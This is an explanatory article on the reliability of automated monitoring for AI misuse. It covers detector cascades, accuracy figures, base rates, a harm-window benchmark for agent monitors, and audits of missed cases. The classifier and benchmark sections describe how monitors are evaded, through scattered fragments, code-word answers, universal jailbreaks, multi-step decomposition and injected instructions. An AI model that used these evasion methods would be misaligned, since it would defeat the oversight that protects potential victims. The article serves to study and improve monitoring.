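# How reliable is automated monitoring for AI misuse? Missed cases, ignored alerts and the people in between

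## What a misuse monitoring chain is and where it can fail

Misuse monitoring means searching an AI system's traffic for people who are using it to cause or prepare serious harm, and responding to what turns up. The companies that run the systems do most of this work. They look at what users type, what the model replies, which images users upload and how each account is used over time. They search for harms such as planned shootings, stalking, malware, biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse material.

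Companies monitor how people use their models because training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves gaps. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a single message to its chatbot ChatGPT can look harmless while a long conversation, or several conversations together, shows something worse. Anthropic monitors its Claude models with classifiers, which are programs that sort text or images into categories. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says these classifiers must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models take in and put out. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for violations of all kinds, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. No staff could read all that text, so an automated system, the monitor, reads it first and people see only what it selects.

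### One conversation, six stages

In an invented case, a man who has lost his warehouse job talks to a chatbot on five evenings. He first complains about a supervisor, later asks which doors stay unlocked at shift change, and on the fifth evening, a Tuesday, writes that he will bring his rifle on Friday. Six things have to go right for anyone to stop him.

A monitor has to cover enough of the conversation to detect misuse. Some of OpenAI's business customers have zero data retention, meaning the company keeps neither prompts nor replies after processing a request. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its existing safety systems for this traffic evaluate each interaction individually. Such a check would assess a question about doors separately from a complaint about a supervisor made on another evening. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing Private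 Safety Processing, an extension of those systems that looks for patterns across related interactions. Anthropic had the same problem and began keeping data for 30 days with its model Claude Fable 5. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse can stretch over many sessions and accounts, so a system that analyses each exchange and then discards it cannot connect the parts.

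Next the monitor has to flag the case, which means giving it a danger score above a set threshold. OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once during a conversation, each meant to detect one type of harm. For computer use and possible hacking, it also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across the account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports alongside automated detection, so another person's complaint may bring in a case that the monitor missed.

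An alert is a flag that reaches a person for a response. A reviewer has to open it in time, in this case before Friday. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations, and can see the surrounding exchange and relevant behaviour over time. OpenAI's description includes no target for how soon they do this.

The reviewer then has to judge the case correctly. OpenAI's reviewers can find a violation or a sign that the user may commit violence, pass the case on for more detailed human review, or dismiss or "deprioritize" it as low risk. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance.

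Once OpenAI decides that a user should be banned, it aims to revoke access immediately, though the case will already have spent hours or days in a queue. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not spelled out the target, means and timing. This wording is firmer than that of eight months earlier, when *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a small team of reviewers and said that OpenAI "may" refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. At that time, OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm, out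 of respect for users' privacy.

Finally, the recipient has to act. The police must identify the man, take the report seriously and reach him before Friday's shift change.

The people at these stages do not always work for the AI company. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can investigate it. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a similar scheme announced for a phased release in autumn 2026, sends flags directly to the customer's staff and requires no review by Anthropic employees. Banks and hospitals asked for this because strict rules govern who may see their records. Customer review works well when the misuse comes from a rogue employee or stolen credentials, but if the firm's managers were responsible, the reviewers would be investigating their own employer.

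### Four ways to lose the case

A missed case is a dangerous case that the monitor never flagged. The warehouse man might spread his questions over three accounts and write about the rifle only in slang, so no score reaches the threshold. A dangerous conversation that the monitor never covered is also a missed case.

An unread alert is a correct flag that no one opened in time. The monitor flags the man on Tuesday night, but the queue is long and a reviewer doesn't open the flag until Saturday.

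A dismissed alert is a correct flag that a reviewer opened but judged harmless. For example, the reviewer might mistake the conversation for a draft of a crime novel and close it.

A declined referral is a case that reviewers found serious and the company chose not to report. For example, reviewers take a user's threat seriously and the company bans his account, but a manager decides that the threat is not imminent enough to report to the police. *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* (Mint) relays a Wall Street Journal account of OpenAI making such a decision months before the user allegedly killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

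People often call unread alerts, dismissed alerts and declined referrals "ignored alerts", and after an attack they tend to group these with missed cases and say "the system failed". But these failures need different fixes. Missed cases call for better classifiers, wider coverage or longer data storage. When OpenAI found in 2025 that content had slipped past its blocks because a classifier underestimated its severity, adjusting the thresholds was a sensible response. Unread alerts call for more reviewers or better prioritization, and dismissed alerts call for more context or a second reader. Declined referrals are a policy matter that depends on the criteria and who applies them. If a company responds to a declined referral by making its monitor more sensitive, it gives the same managers more cases to decline and lengthens the queue for its reviewers.

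The police can also do nothing about a sound report. None of the four names fits that failure, because the company has done its part, but the man with the rifle is still free to act.

### What counts as a good response

A response can stop the user's access, warn someone or inform the police. The mildest responses need no reviewer. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt mid-conversation when a classifier flags a user as possibly seeking spam or malware, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the model from answering. Constantin reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when a user appears fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings. She also notes that since July 2026 parents with linked accounts get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

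The response needed depends on the harm. Cutting off access may be enough to stop a spammer who needs the model to write his messages, but it does little to stop someone who already has a rifle and has planned an attack.

In one American case, an alert passed through every stage of the chain. According to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report that relies on the German newspaper Bild, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT how he meant to abduct, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems detected the messages, an employee read them, and the company told the FBI, which told investigators in Palm Beach, Florida. A court gave him eight years of probation and forbade him to contact the woman or own a firearm.

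Even when every step of the chain is completed, it may remain uncertain whether the flag was correct, because nobody can observe what the person would have done had no one stepped in. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) recounts press reports of a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only the man's queries, without ChatGPT's replies.

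A response can also be correct but too late. Suppose the reviewer believes the warehouse man's messages, the manager approves the referral and the police take it seriously, but they knock on his door on Saturday, the day after the shooting. Any definition of an adequate response therefore needs a deadline based on when the dangerous person plans to act, not on the company's working hours.

### How to measure the monitor

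Four quantities describe how well a monitor separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. The example below uses invented numbers for a monitor that has scored 1,000 cases.

| | Truly dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous, and flags 80 of the dangerous cases and 45 of the harmless ones. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases that are dangerous (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flags that are for dangerous cases (80 of 125, or 64%).

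Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single column, so they can stay the same when dangerous cases become rarer. Precision uses both columns, so the same monitor would have much lower precision in real traffic, where far fewer than a tenth of cases are dangerous.

Reviewers open only the flagged cases, so they can count how many were dangerous and estimate precision. Nobody has opened the unflagged cases, which include the 20 missed ones and 855 harmless ones. A company can therefore know its precision fairly well while knowing almost nothing about its sensitivity.

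In November 2026, OpenAI released *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* along with a classifier for finding child sexual abuse images. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that in the company's early internal evaluations, the classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% and found roughly as many abusive images as the existing system. Flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. These figures are consistent, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52 flagged images instead of 100 raises precision by a factor of 1.9. That is a large gain for the reviewers who have to look at these images. But the comparison with the older system doesn't show how many abusive images both systems miss.

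Appeals are a weak guide to the opposite error, action against harmless users. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher or lower, because people who appeal are not a random sample of banned users. Some harmless users presumably open an account elsewhere instead of appealing.

### From the monitor to the whole chain

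The end-to-end response rate is the share of dangerous cases that receive an adequate response in time. For cases that enter through the monitor and need a person's judgment and an outside recipient, it is a product of six probabilities:

P(response) = P(C) × P(F | C) × P(R | C, F) × P(J | C, F, R) × P(A | C, F, R, J) × P(T | C, F, R, J, A)

All six terms refer to truly dangerous cases. C means that monitoring covers the case, F that the monitor flags it, R that a person reviews it in time, J that the reviewer judges it correctly, A that the company takes the right action or refers the case, and T that the recipient acts adequately before the harm. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(F | C) is the monitor's sensitivity on the traffic it covers, which is one of the six factors. If a case requires only a ban, the last factor drops out.

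Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the factors are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.85, 0.7 and 0.6. Their product is 0.23, so fewer than one in four dangerous cases gets an adequate response, even though no single stage looks disastrous. Increasing the monitor's sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.99 would raise the product only to 0.29, while increasing the recipient's factor from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.35.

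The chain can be no more reliable than its weakest stage, because later stages cannot recover cases that have already been lost. If the police act in time on six of every ten sound reports, four dangerous cases in ten will not get an adequate response even if every other stage works perfectly.

Each probability in the formula has to be measured on the cases its conditions specify. A reviewer may recognise 95% of the dangerous conversations that the monitor flags but only 60% of a random sample of dangerous conversations, because the monitor tends to flag the blatant ones. The correct figure for the formula is 95%. Multiplying rates that different teams measured on different sets of cases can make the result too high or too low. Changing one factor can also change others. For example, a lower threshold raises P(F | C) but also sends more harmless cases to the same reviewers, which may reduce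 P(R | C, F).

The figures that companies publish are not enough to calculate this formula. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, how the total compares with earlier quarters, or how many users or conversations it came from. Referrals could rise because of an increase in dangerous users, a more sensitive monitor or a lower threshold for contacting the police. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 that will cover the effectiveness of its safeguards in the second half of 2026, but it has not yet said which measures it will report.

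## How automated systems flag dangerous use, and what their accuracy figures mean

Companies usually build a monitor from several detectors. Some compare files, some score single messages and some read whole conversations. A detector can only flag what it reads, and reading more takes more computing power, so every design trades coverage against computing power.

### What the detectors read

The simplest detector, hash-matching, works only on files. A match is strong evidence because two different images very rarely have the same digital fingerprint. But the list of known fingerprints covers only images that someone has already found and reported, so hash-matching misses new images. It would also miss the warehouse worker in the earlier example, who uploads no files.

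For text, the method that needs the least computing power is a small classifier that scores one message at a time. OpenAI used one in ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses websites and carries out tasks. According to OpenAI's July 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), this classifier checks only whether a text is about biology, so a student's question about yeast and a request for help growing a pathogen both go on to a second check.

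Anthropic's detector that needs the least computation is a linear probe. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no extra computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. In training, the team averaged the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word could not get a harmless text flagged.

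A classifier that reads a message in isolation misses any meaning that depends on the surrounding text. Anthropic's older system checked the user's prompt with one classifier and the model's reply with another, and people hired to attack it got past it in two ways. Some scattered fragments of a harmful question across a harmless text and had the model put them back together. Others had the model answer in code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the question. Cunningham and colleagues then tried a single "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. The new rate is about half the old one, but it is very uncertain because it is based on only two weaknesses.

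A larger language model can judge a conversation against a written policy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's version, called a safety reasoner, decides which category of a threat taxonomy a response belongs to, if any, and blocks responses in the high-risk categories. A model like this could connect the warehouse worker's anger at his supervisor with his question about unlocked doors if both are in the text it receives. It cannot check whether he owns a rifle or is writing a novel.

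OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is typically clear only from the wider context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also mentions a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations.

Running a large model over every message would be expensive, so companies arrange detectors in a cascade. A first stage that needs little computing checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a second stage that needs more. The first stage can raise many false flags because each one only leads to a second check. In Anthropic's design from late 2025, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Cunningham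 and colleagues report that this takes about one-fortieth of the computing that their exchange classifier needed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has a similar arrangement for higher-risk uses. If activation classifiers detect a worrying pattern, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

A cascade can't flag more dangerous cases than its first stage passes on. If the probe gives the warehouse worker a low score, the better second classifier never receives his conversation. Companies therefore set the first threshold low. In an earlier two-stage version, Anthropic chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of its own red-team examples (attacks staged by testers). That threshold sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

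These real-time checks have to finish before the user reads the reply. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers offline, where speed matters less, to find attempts to get around its safeguards. It exempts some users from the real-time blocking.

The last kind of detector adds up signals across an account's activity. At OpenAI, accounts that reach set thresholds for biological, chemical or cyber risk may go to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a person. Repeated borderline requests can take an account over the threshold even if no single request would. This matters most for slow projects. In its threat analysis for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI concluded that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need to keep probing the model for weeks or months.

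Account scores fail when the account doesn't correspond to one person. If the warehouse worker used three accounts, no single score would reflect everything he wrote. When a business serves thousands of people through one OpenAI account, one score covers all of them. OpenAI lets these customers attach a "safety identifier" to their traffic so that it can trace behaviour to an individual user, but the customer has to supply the identifier.

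### The published figures

Developers have released several accuracy figures for these systems, nearly all from tests that they designed and ran themselves.

| Detector | Test cases | Sensitivity | Errors on harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology topic classifier (July 2025) | Texts resembling live traffic | 96.0% of biology content | Precision 73.7% |
| OpenAI, biology reasoning monitor (July 2025) | Hard cases with labels by biology experts | 83.8% | Precision 64.7% |
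| OpenAI, whole biology monitor for GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Hard cases, real and synthetic | 94.8% | Not published |
| OpenAI, whole cyber monitor for GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Hard cases, real and synthetic | 80.6% | Not published |
| Anthropic, nuclear classifier (August 2025) | Synthetic prompts | 94.8% | No false positives |
| Anthropic, constitutional classifiers (December 2025) | Live traffic | Not published | 0.05% of queries flagged |

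The highest figure in the table is for recognising biology in general, whether dangerous or harmless. OpenAI's topic classifier found 96% of the texts about biology, at a threshold OpenAI had chosen to find at least 95%. This figure doesn't show whether the classifier recognises dangerous biology more or less often than harmless biology. A user who disguises a request so that it no longer looks like biology would get past this stage.

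OpenAI deliberately made the reasoning monitor's test difficult by including successful attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk research. The monitor's sensitivity of 83.8% on this test therefore probably understates how well it detects blatant requests. Its precision of 64.7% doesn't apply to live traffic, where dangerous cases are rarer. OpenAI said it had favoured catching dangerous cases even though this would sometimes block safe uses.

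A year later, OpenAI tested the whole GPT-5.6 cascade on one set of cases, which avoids combining rates measured on different sets. The set contained borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from live traffic, conversations found by OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples of behaviour OpenAI had not seen in use. For biology, the system caught 87.7% when it scanned prompts, 89.7% when it scanned the model's output and 94.8% overall, presumably because a flag on either one was enough. The corresponding cyber figures were lower, at 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%.

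OpenAI published no false-positive rate with these figures, which makes them hard to judge, because a monitor that flagged every conversation would have 100% sensitivity. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It acknowledges that this inconveniences harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. It is unknown how much of the additional blocked activity was misuse.

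We can also learn little about determined attackers from the cyber figure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards. These are methods that work across many forbidden requests without redesign. The institute often needed only hours to develop one. OpenAI worked to block the specific methods the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

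Anthropic's nuclear classifier has the same sensitivity as OpenAI's biology monitor, 94.8%, but this was measured on a very different test. Anthropic developed the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. After testing Claude for a year, NNSA staff gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from those about energy, medicine or policy. The agency couldn't share classified information and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' data, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts for the test, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. The classifier wrongly flagged none of the harmless prompts and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

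The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones, and its error rate over the whole set was 3.8%. About 73% of the prompts must therefore have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2), which leaves only about 80 harmless prompts in a set of 300. When a test produces no errors, a common statistical rule puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate at 3 divided by the number of trials. Anthropic's result is therefore compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 4%.

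By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on a limited amount of Claude traffic, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It soon produced false positives, flagging some conversations that were only about the news when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the headlines. It also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but has not published rates for that traffic.

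The constitutional classifiers are the only system in the table with an error figure from live traffic. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules, the "constitution", in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the newest version in a shadow deployment, meaning it scored real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which the team compares with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

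That comparison may overstate the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of production queries. Their exchange classifier refused 0.038% and their first cascade 0.036%. The final system refuses slightly more than either, but it is cheaper to run and more resistant to attack. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness but no method that extracted detailed answers to all eight test questions.

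These attack results measure how hard the safeguard is to break. Cunningham and colleagues did not measure its sensitivity on live traffic, but they came closer by running tests on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks. When their best probe was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Some attacks fail because the model itself gives no useful answer, so 1.4% isn't the share that the probe missed.

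### Ten million conversations a day

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its monitor flags 95% of dangerous conversations (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Each day it flags 95 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are for dangerous conversations.

The general formula for precision is:

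precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Only one in 100,000 conversations here is dangerous, so even a tiny error rate among the harmless ones produces far more false flags than true ones. Raising sensitivity to 100% would add five true flags and leave precision at about 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to nearly 9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless conversations.

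In 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson argued that the false-alarm rate is what limits the usefulness of intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins in computer records. Break-ins account for so few of the records that a system can catch nearly all of them and still produce alarms that are almost all false. The same reasoning applies to misuse monitoring, because misuse is also a small share of the activity being checked.

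A second stage helps a lot. Suppose it checks the 10,095 flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first stage | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | about 85 | about 200 | 30% |

The company now has about 285 alerts a day, which a large enough team of reviewers could read. But the second stage discards about 10 dangerous conversations, in addition to the 5 that the first stage misses, so about 15 of the 100 never reach a person. The company could only estimate that number, for example by sampling conversations that the monitor did not flag.

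The precision of 30% is based on an assumed 100 dangerous conversations a day. If there were only 10, the same two stages would produce about 9 true alerts and 200 false ones, a precision of 4%. With 1,000, precision would be about 81%. If a company's precision falls, its monitor may have become worse or it may have fewer dangerous users.

Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% would produce 5,000 flags in 10 million conversations. If 100 of those conversations were dangerous and the classifiers caught all of them, 2% of the flags would be correct. Anthropic has not published how many dangerous requests it actually receives.

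The second stage in the example works well only because its errors differ from those of the first. If both stages react to the same alarming words, the second will keep most of the first's false flags. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

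Requiring a higher score before the same monitor raises an alarm may not help. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from monitors that watch AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks. Across the four combinations of monitor and test set, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were for safe behaviour. True and false alarms had such similar scores that no cutoff cleanly separated them. The share of false alarms would be larger in live traffic, where unsafe cases are rarer than in these benchmarks.

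New information can separate harmful conversations from harmless ones when a score cannot. Anthropic cleared the false nuclear flags on conversations about the Middle East by summarising several flagged conversations together, which made them recognisable as discussions of current events.

### When the flag arrives

Sensitivity counts a flag as a success even if it comes after the user has what he wanted. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, University of Oxford, October 2026) presents a benchmark that takes timing into account. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent working with simulated tools. In the multi-step cases, a user splits a harmful goal into between three and thirteen requests that look innocent on their own. The benchmark also includes injection cases, in which an outsider hides a harmful instruction in something the agent reads,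 such as an email.

Each harmful transcript has a harm window. It opens at the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful and closes when the agent takes the action that accomplishes the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to a harmful step at message 25 and completes the goal at message 68. A first flag at message 1 would be early, one at message 40 timely and one at message 71 late. Only the first flag counts, so a monitor that reacts too soon gets no credit for flagging again inside the window. At any given threshold, sensitivity is the sum of three shares:

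sensitivity = early share + timely share + late share

Pramod and colleagues allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. The results below are for multi-step cases, with Google's model Gemma 4 as the monitor.

| What the monitor does | Sensitivity | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and scores only the agent's current message | 0.784 | 0.334 |
| Reads the conversation so far and scores every message | 0.956 | 0.166 |
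| Reads the conversation so far and scores the agent's actions | 0.943 | 0.433 |
| Picks out relevant passages, then scores them | 0.932 | 0.495 |

The last three monitors flagged more than 90% of the harmful transcripts, but even the best of them placed its first flag within the window in only half. Almost all of the other first flags came before the window. The researchers inspected 21 of these early flags and found that many fell on preparatory steps that did not directly cause harm. In one case, nothing in the conversation up to the flag was harmful.

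Part of the gap depends on when the researchers started counting flags as timely. The monitor that scores every message often flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it, and even one message too soon counted as early. When the researchers also accepted flags up to four messages before the window, the timely share rose by 0.14 to 0.27 for the five monitors they compared. The results also look better than they would be in use because the researchers chose the threshold with the best timely share on the same data they used for scoring. With thresholds set beforehand on separate data, Gemma's timely share in the multi-step cases fell by about 0.12 on average.

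The downside of an early flag depends on the response. If the flag automatically stops the agent, it may interrupt harmless work. If it goes to a person, they have more time to act. In the warehouse worker's case, a flag on the first evening would give reviewers the most time, but they would have only a complaint about a supervisor to read.

The benchmark also counts some flags as false that a company might want. Pramod and colleagues made copies of the multi-step cases in which the agent refuses at the point where it would otherwise have committed to something harmful. With most of the models tested, monitors that score the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. They treat these flags as errors because the agent does nothing harmful. But a company looking for dangerous people may care about the request, because someone who has been refused help with an attack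 may still be planning it.

The 10% limit on false positives is also far too loose for live traffic. At the invented company, a 10% rate would produce a million false flags a day instead of 10,000. A stricter threshold would reduce sensitivity, so a result above 0.9 on this benchmark doesn't support the 95% assumed in the example.

All the transcripts are at least partly synthetic. One Gemma model wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools, and language models marked where the harm began in the multi-step cases. When a second model marked 40 of the transcripts, it chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. Pramod and colleagues make no claim about users who try to evade a monitor, and their main results come from fixed transcripts in which nobody changes tactics after a flag.

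## Estimating the cases a monitor misses

In a benchmark, researchers know which transcripts are harmful, so they can count how many the monitor failed to flag. In live traffic, nobody knows this in advance, and reviewers normally read only what the monitor flags. To learn the monitor's sensitivity on live traffic, a company has to check some of the unflagged transcripts and use them to estimate how many harmful ones the monitor missed in total.

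### Verification bias

Doctors face the same problem with screening tests. They rarely biopsy someone whose test was normal, so they mainly learn the true condition of patients who tested positive. This distorts any accuracy figure based only on patients who had a biopsy, a problem statisticians call verification bias.

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) invent an example in which 500 people are scanned for cancer. Doctors then biopsy most of those with abnormal scans but only a tenth of those with normal ones.

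| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But that figure leaves out 360 people with normal scans who never had a biopsy. A widely used correction, named after Begg and Greenes, assumes that patients with the same scan result have the same rate of cancer whether or not they had a biopsy. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which implies 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which implies 50 among all 400 patients with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

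For a misuse monitor, the same correction is:

sensitivity = (F × f) / (F × f + U × u)

F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations, and f and u are the shares of each group that reviewers find dangerous. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for three screening tests at once, which could suit a monitor built from several detectors.

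The correction also assumes that only the test result influenced which cases were checked. But companies may review an unflagged conversation because another user complained or the police asked about it. These conversations are more likely to be dangerous than other unflagged ones, so applying their rate of misuse to all unflagged traffic would greatly overestimate the number of missed cases. Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations avoids this bias.

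Even a fair sample gives an unstable estimate when it contains few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, compared with 87% for one cancer and 100% for none. Cronin and Vickers also re-examined a published study of a swab test for cervical cancer that had found no missed cases and so reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

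### Auditing unflagged conversations at random

The simplest audit takes a random sample of unflagged conversations and has reviewers read them. If a share p of unflagged conversations is dangerous, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which also gave the limit on the false-positive rate of Anthropic's nuclear classifier. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing dangerous, the upper limit on the share of unflagged conversations that are dangerous is 0.1%. For the invented company with 10 million conversations a day, that is up to 10,000 missed cases a day, although the example assumed only 100 dangerous conversations in total.

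Finding no dangerous conversations in a random sample barely helps distinguish a good monitor from a useless one. A sample of 3,000 would contain none of the missed conversations 97% of the time if the monitor missed all 100 dangerous ones, and 99.9% of the time if it missed only five.

To lower the upper limit to 10 misses a day, or one in a million conversations, the company would need to review about 3 million conversations and find no dangerous case. At one minute per conversation, this would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 people working full time for a year. The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous conversation they read. If they recognise only 80%, the limit from reviewing 3,000 conversations rises from 10,000 misses a day to 12,500.

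Lawyers use a similar audit, called an elusion test. When a party to a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents, it often uses search terms or software to find them in a huge collection of emails. Lawyers then read a random sample of the documents the search left out to estimate elusion, which is the share of all the left-out documents that are relevant. *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (e-Discovery Team, 2012) describes a version in which lawyers first decide how much elusion they can accept and calculate the sample size from that. The search passes if the sample contains no relevant documents, though there may still be some among the documents nobody read.

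In technology-assisted document review, a customary sample size is 2,399 documents, which gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls lawyers' attachment to this number an "odd fixation". The margin would be too wide to be useful for misuse monitoring, because 2 percentage points of 10 million conversations is 200,000 conversations.

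An elusion test went wrong in this way in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023), a patent case in which the court had appointed Favro to settle disputes over emails. Deal Genius had produced 54 documents from its searches, then sampled 2,397 of the remaining ones and found 2 relevant. The elusion rate was only 0.08%, but the remaining set had grown to 662,502 documents, so Favro estimated that it still contained about 530 relevant ones, ten times as many as the searches had produced. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% interval is wide, from about 70 to 2,000.

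A new search using two people's names then found 28 more relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. A random sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times in ten. Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search. He also noted that the remaining set included possibly hundreds of thousands of emails outside the scope of the case. These lowered the elusion rate without improving the search. Similarly, a chatbot company's miss rate per conversation would fall if it gained millions of harmless users, even if its monitor still missed just as many dangerous ones.

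Repeating the audit until it passes makes the result unreliable. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes lawyers who retrain their software on each failed sample and draw another, until a sample contains no relevant documents. If a bad monitor has a 5% chance of passing any one audit and retraining doesn't improve it, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. A company that reports a clean audit should also report how many audits it ran.

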